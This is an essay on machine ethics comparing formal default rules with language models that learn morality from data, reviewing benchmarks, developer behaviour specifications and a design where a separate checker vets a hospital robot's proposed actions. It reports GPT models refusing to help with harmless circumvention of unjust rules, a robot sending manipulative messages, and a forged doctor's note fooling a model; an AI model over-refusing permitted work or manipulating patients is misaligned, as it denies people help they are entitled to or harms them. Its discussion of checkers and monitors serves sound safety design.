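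Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, reached a similar conclusion by arguing that a fact can be a reason for an action in one situation and a reason against it in another, a view called holism about reasons. For example, a visitor's enjoyment is usually a reason in favour of a hospital visit. But if he would enjoy it because he likes frightening the patient, his enjoyment is a reason to keep him out. Dancy inferred that morality doesn't depend on general principles at all.

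Horty accepts that reasons vary in this way and uses default rules to test whether Dancy's conclusion follows. In the hospital, one rule could allow visits that people would enjoy. Another could exclude enjoyment as a reason if the visitor wants to frighten the patient, and a third could require R2 to refuse such visitors. The visitor's enjoyment then counts in some situations and not in others, but the rules stay the same. So holism by itself doesn't rule out general principles.

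Particularists also have to explain why some facts matter so much more often than others. If anything can be a reason in the right circumstances, then pain and the colour of a patient's slippers seem to have the same moral status. *Turning on Default Reasons* (McKeever and Ridge, 2007) discusses this "flattening" of the moral landscape as an objection to particularism. A nurse can safely assume before meeting a patient that pain will matter and slippers won't. Default rules express this kind of assumption well because they let R2 start from what usually matters and change its verdict if it learns something unusual.

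These replies are fairly strong against Dancy's argument but weaker against McDowell's. Default rules can represent an exception once somebody has thought of it, but the list of possible exceptions may be endless. Learning from corrections lets the list grow, but each correction comes after the robot has made the mistake. R2 also has to recognise that this visitor wants to frighten this patient, and McDowell would say that moral judgment consists mostly of recognising such things.

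Formalists can answer that a hospital needs rules only for the decisions that R2 makes, and that R2 can stop and call a person when the rules don't give a verdict. This is sensible up to a point, and Bringsjord and colleagues never claimed that people could write a code for every part of life. But in McDowell's cases, a rule applies and gives the wrong answer. R2 can prove that the answer follows from its rules, so it acts on it without calling anyone.

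The hospital can measure how often this happens on a particular ward by having staff record every decision they have to overrule and whether it needed a new exception. If new exceptions become rare after a year, the rules are good enough for that ward, even if McDowell is right about morality in general. If new exceptions are still needed just as often, the hospital should give those decisions back to people. Staff would also have to review a random sample of the decisions that nobody complained about, because a patient may not know that R2 applied the wrong rule to her.

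## Do language models that learn ethics from data make formal rules unnecessary?

McDowell thought that moral judgment is mostly a matter of recognising what matters in a situation. If he was right, a machine that has learned from a vast number of examples might do better than one with a list of rules. A nurse can tell a language model in one sentence that a patient has stopped taking her heart medicine and doesn't want the doctor to know. The model's reply will cover confidentiality, the danger to the patient and the option of talking to her first. Nobody had to define predicates for these considerations, and the same model can also handle questions about a tax return or a quarrel between neighbours.

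The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, argues that general-purpose agents need this ability. An agent that can use any software will face far more kinds of situations than anyone can write rules for. Any rules people write will be incomplete and ambiguous, so something has to interpret them, and asking a person every time would defeat the purpose of having agents. Lazar used to consider machine ethics mostly a waste of time, and he calls some of its proposals "obviously ludicrous", including putting Kant's categorical imperative into code, as Lindner and Bentzen did.

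Lazar accepts that designers can avoid the need for interpretation by limiting what an agent does, but thinks this would give up a lot of value. A hospital might accept that loss for R2, which may need only a few dozen kinds of action, but a company that sells a general assistant would not.

### A network with a moral textbook

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) took the bottom-up approach, training a neural network called Delphi on 1.7 million judgments that crowd workers had made about everyday situations. Delphi called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. A programmer would have had to write those exceptions by hand. On situations it hadn't seen, Delphi gave the crowd's answer 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for the general-purpose model GPT-3. Jiang and colleagues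 concluded that developers need to teach models morality explicitly, and acknowledged that Delphi was biased and inconsistent.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected to the whole project. Some of Delphi's judgments weren't moral ones. For example, it called drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is sensible medical advice, but drinking it wrongs nobody. Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a model of what people believe, and Talat and colleagues replied that calling an act wrong is telling people what to do. They also argued that an average of opinions can't replace ethics, because people change their norms by arguing and dissenting. A model trained on the majority's opinions in 1850 would probably have advised women not to ask for the vote. Where the datasets behind Delphi recorded annotators' demographics, most annotators were white and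 lived in the United States.

Several of these objections apply to formal methods too. The voting system for self-driving cars also averages opinions, and R2 also tells people what to do. But Talat and colleagues' last objection, that nobody can hold Delphi responsible, is a more serious problem for models that learn ethics from data. If R2 follows a bad rule, the hospital can find out who approved it, whereas nobody approved Delphi's verdict on any particular case.

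Later research suggests that models need less moral teaching than Jiang and colleagues thought. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested four models that had been trained only to predict text, not to behave as assistants. An algorithm made each model label about 2,000 claims from Delphi's textbook as true or false, without showing it any human answers. The algorithm started with a few random labels and kept revising them to find a set in which each label was easy to predict from the others and no two contradicted each other. Every model's final labels matched the human ones at least 81 percent of the time.

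So a good deal of ordinary morality is already in the text that models learn from. That text may include some of the test itself, since many of its situations come from Reddit, which the models have probably read. The models did worst on utilitarian questions, which asked them to pick the more pleasant of two situations. Two of the four models got only 60 percent right, while guessing would get about half.

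### What a score of 70 means

A model can give the right answer for a bad reason. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, warn that existing tests may reveal too little about moral reasoning. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tries to test the reasoning itself. For each of its 1,000 dilemmas, an expert in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for a good analysis and weighted each from −3 (a critical mistake to include) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed the criteria. A language model judges which of them an answer meets.

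On average, the models tested satisfied 81 percent of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only 48 percent of those for explaining how competing considerations fit together. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 41.5 percent, but the models' individual scores average 47.9.) In one dilemma, coaches worried that an AI chess tutor would weaken students' thinking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not infer that the students might therefore play worse in their next tournament.

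These scores are hard to interpret. In several model families the smallest model scored highest, probably because it wrote out more of its reasoning and so had more chances to meet a criterion. Chiu and colleagues also calculated a length-corrected score, but Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that this rewards short answers that hide the reasoning. Good human answers don't score especially well. When Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write high-quality analyses of 30 dilemmas, in about 500 words each, two groups of experts averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1.

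Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the test was unfair because the philosophers had to list everything a good analysis might consider, while the models had to write one analysis, and nobody fits every relevant point into a single answer. They therefore gave models the philosophers' task on 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of the philosophers' lists the models' lists covered.

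| Model | Share of the philosophers' criteria in the model's list | Score for an open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

This is strong evidence that models can name the considerations philosophers care about. Even LLaMA 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, named most of them.

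Zhu and Lazar then looked at why open answers scored lower. They found that 44 percent of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. Some required two things at once. After rewriting those criteria, they scored 13 models again, and the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The second result is less convincing. Two of the models under test helped to revise the test. GPT-5.4 chose which criteria to rewrite and proposed the new wording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed it. Looser criteria will also raise any model's score. After the revision, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Either the small model analyses dilemmas almost as well as the large one, or the revised test no longer measures the difference between them.

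Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that this kind of scoring can't establish whether a recommendation follows from the considerations before it. Formal systems are strongest at showing this. The conclusion of R2's proof follows from its premises, even though the starting premise may be foolish.

### A bad smell and a hit-and-run

A model's knowledge of what matters is useful only if it determines what the model does. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) borrows an idea from psychology, where some experiments suggest that people are more helpful when they can smell cinnamon rolls. The researchers put a short, irrelevant story or picture before a moral question. In a pleasant story, "you" might have a picnic, and in an unpleasant one, you might notice a foul smell. The question then describes a choice you face "later". Some choices were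 easy, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run or ignore them.

LLaMA 3.2 3B, the same small model that could name 81 percent of the philosophers' considerations, reacted most strongly on the easy choices. After an unpleasant story, it was on average 30 percentage points less likely to choose the moral option. In another test, unpleasant stories made Gemma 3 4B 48 percentage points more likely to call other people's behaviour wrong. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made some of them worse.

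Much of LLaMA's drop came from having any extra text at all, rather than from emotion. On the easy choices, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the moral option by at most 9 percentage points more than dull ones did. Most of the models were also tiny. GPT-4.1, the one large model in the study, reacted less, and Shaw and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results extend to stronger models.

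Lazar's group has since added the same distractors, and other kinds of noise, to 1,000 new cases. It asked models to list the morally relevant facts instead of choosing an action, and the noise left the lists largely unchanged. Lazar concludes that models "see right through the noise", though he adds that the test may be too easy to reveal differences between good models. The two findings are compatible, because a model could list the right facts and still let a bad smell influence its choice.

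Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models changed their moral answers when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". R2's prover doesn't have this weakness, because a detail can't affect the proof unless a formula mentions it. For the same reason, R2 would ignore a smell of gas unless somebody had thought to write a formula about it.

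### The right answer for another reason

Julia Haas and colleagues, in a 2026 paper in *Nature*, distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives acceptable answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of the considerations that matter (UAB Reporter, 2026). Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but less so if you are planning her surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A test of competence would change details of both kinds and check that only the relevant ones affect the answer. It would also use unfamiliar cases, since models have been trained on the standard dilemmas and what people wrote about them. Joshua May, a co-author, doesn't believe that current models are competent, but thinks later ones might be.

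Even if a model's answers are right, a hospital has reason to care whether the model is competent, because it can test only a small fraction of the situations a robot will meet. According to the paper, competence is probably the best evidence that a model will go on giving good answers at scale.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared people's reasons with models' reasons on 500 short moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the majority's verdict 88 to 89 percent of the time. In one question, a driver says he doesn't have to pay a toll because he stole the car. All three people and every model rejected this excuse. Two of the people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong.

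In general, when judging excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often (38 percent), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 percent of the time. The models' answers seemed to depend on the most shocking fact in the story rather than on whether that fact was relevant to the duty. That could cause mistakes in other cases. For example, if someone who promised to drive a friend home says, "I can't, because I've been drinking," a model could label the excuse "morally wrong" because the drinking may be blameworthy, even though it is an excellent reason not to drive.

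The study had only five annotators, all from Central Europe, and they didn't agree much with one another. When they picked the moral principles behind a verdict on an excuse, the overlap between two people's choices was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the overlap between a person's and a model's was 0.24. So the evidence that models differ from people is much stronger for "irrelevant" and "morally wrong" than for the choice of principles. A model's stated reason may also differ from what produced its answer.

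Kierans and colleagues formally distinguish between what they call the value problem and the norm problem. To solve the value problem, a model has to predict P(j | q, π), the probability that a population π would give judgment j on question q. To solve the norm problem, it has to produce a judgment and a justification that follows from the principles of a particular ethical theory. A model can solve either problem without solving the other. Delphi addressed the value problem, and Olson's and Singh's Kantian programs address the norm problem.

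Kierans and colleagues complain that researchers often measure values and report them as norms, because psychologists have good questionnaires about values and nobody has an equivalent for norms. They want shared formal descriptions of what each ethical theory requires. Existing results illustrate the need. The models that Alizadeh and colleagues tested did worst on utilitarian questions, while Chiu and colleagues found that models did best when asked to reason as utilitarians or Kantians. The two studies tested different models, but they also had different ideas of what a utilitarian question is. People may therefore need formal ethics to examine language models, even if the models take over moral reasoning.

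### Ethics written in prose

Developers now write down how their models should behave, but in ordinary language. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models explains values and reasons at length and generally relies more on good judgment than on strict rules, but it also includes a short list of things Claude must never do. OpenAI's Model Spec focuses more on authority. It ranks instructions by who gives them, so OpenAI's own rules override those of a company using the model, and the company's override the user's.

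The Model Spec's ranking resembles the ordered principles of formal systems, and it settles conflicts between a company and a user. Unlike those principles, it can't by itself settle a conflict between two principles from the same source, so the model has to interpret the text.

Lazar prefers Anthropic's approach and suspects that it partly explains the success of Anthropic's coding agent. That is only a guess, since the two companies' models differ in many other ways. A study by Pattison, Manuali and Lazar provides some better evidence about how models treat rules. They wrote cases in which a user wants help getting around an unjust, absurd or illegitimate rule and helping would harm nobody. They also wrote comparison cases in which refusing would be right.

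According to Lazar, the GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case, and Grok helped in nearly all of them. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the two apart. Lazar blames the Model Spec for GPT's refusals, but this would be more convincing if somebody had compared the same model trained on two different documents. A formal system with the rule "never help a user break a rule" would have done as badly as GPT, and one with an exception for unjust rules would need a way to recognise injustice.

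The document also has to influence the model in situations its training didn't cover, and Anthropic's researchers have published mixed findings on whether training carries over in this way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in one test with fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the models' results on it, but not in separate audits. So reasons appear to carry over to new situations better than examples of correct behaviour do. But Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that alignment training often fails to carry over, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often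 changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Lazar's group found something similar when it tested whether models' preferences are consistent. It took statements that can vary in degree and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most important, such as saving 1, 5, 20 or more lives. The model then chose between each version and an unrelated alternative, such as preserving a famous painting. If a model chooses the painting over saving 5 people, it shouldn't choose saving 1 person over the painting. The best models scored between 70 and 80 percent on respecting this kind of order, while a model without assistant training scored 10 percent. They did better on topics close to their alignment training than on unfamiliar ones.

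A planner that adds up points can't make this mistake, because if each life saved is worth a positive number of points, saving more lives always scores higher. But somebody has to choose the points, and the planner can't take paintings into account unless somebody has assigned points to them.

### Letting the model read and a program check

Language models are better than formal programs at interpreting situations but less reliable at sticking to a principle. An obvious solution is to have a language model interpret the situation and propose an action, then have a separate program check the action against a few explicit rules before it is carried out.

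Researchers on both sides have moved in this direction. Jiang and colleagues consider Delphi incomplete. They cite John Rawls, who thought that ethics needs "work from both ends", with people adjusting their theories to fit common moral sense but also rejecting popular beliefs that are unjust. Delphi supplies only the common sense, so they expect it to need top-down constraints as well. On the formal side, *Formal Raising* starts from yes-or-no answers about which principles an action would violate, and a language model could supply those answers. Shaw and colleagues suggest separating fact-gathering from the decision and giving the model that decides only the core facts of the case, so that irrelevant details such as a bad smell can't influence it.

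Some combinations of this kind have been tested, though not in hospitals. Alizadeh and colleagues used a simple algorithm in which the language model supplies the judgments and an explicit rule penalises contradictions. It raised Mistral 7B's score on everyday moral questions from 67 to 96 percent, but they don't report how much of the gain came from the rule and how much from making the labels predict one another. In legal tests by Dou and colleagues, having the model write a program helped greatly with baggage fees but not with immigration appeals.

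What the checker guarantees depends on what its rules mention. Suppose R2 can give paracetamol, and the hospital sets a limit of 4 grams in 24 hours:

dose + total given in the last 24 hours ≤ 4 grams

The checker needs only the size of the proposed dose and the record of earlier ones, so it blocks the fifth gram even if someone fools the language model with a forged doctor's note or the model reasons badly after reading a long and upsetting conversation. No amount of moral training gives a hospital a comparable guarantee.

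The proof applies only if every dose goes through the checker and the record is complete. R2 must therefore have no other way of opening the medicine cabinet. If the patient's daughter has given her two tablets without recording them, the total is wrong and the proof doesn't apply.

Now suppose the hospital adds a rule that R2 must not manipulate patients, and a language model labels each message for the checker. Say R2 sends 10,000 messages a night and 20 of them are manipulative. A model that catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would stop 19 manipulative messages, let one reach a patient, and flag about 100 harmless ones. Staff would have to review about 120 messages a night. Reducing false alarms usually means missing more manipulative messages.

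Lazar uses this kind of problem to argue that outside controls don't remove the need for moral competence, because something has to make the moral judgment automatically whether the safeguard is inside the model or outside it. He is right about manipulation but wrong about the paracetamol limit, because people made that judgment once, when they set the limit. So the best rules for a checker mention only what a computer can record, such as doses, recipients, payments and deletions. A hospital can often replace a vague rule that is hard to check, such as "respect the patient's privacy", with an easily checked one, such as "send no records outside the hospital without a signed form", which prevents some of the worst violations.

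For the rules that do need labels, the hospital should be careful about letting the model that proposes an action also label it, because whatever misled the model the first time may mislead it again. A second model that sees only the proposed action and the relevant facts is less likely to repeat the mistake, although two models trained on similar text may make the same errors. The leading models that Machidon and colleagues tested agreed with one another more than the people did.

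The same study points to a less obvious problem, which is that a model can reach the right verdict with the wrong label. If the model gives only a verdict, it may not matter much that it calls the toll-booth excuse "morally wrong" where people call it "irrelevant", because the driver has to pay either way. But a checker works from the labels, and its rules might treat the two kinds of excuse differently, perhaps by alerting security about immoral ones. A driver who has been drinking and refuses to drive his friend home could then set off an alarm for doing the right thing. The hospital therefore has to test each label separately before connecting the model to a checker, even if the model's overall verdicts are excellent.

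It also has to test whether the model answers "unknown" when a fact is missing. The checker can treat that answer as a reason to stop and call a nurse, just as R2 stops when it finds no proof, but this safeguard fails if the model guesses instead. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) lists recognizing missing facts among the abilities that moral tests of language models have neglected. Most tests give the model a tidy scenario with all the important facts included, while nurses usually have to work with less complete information.
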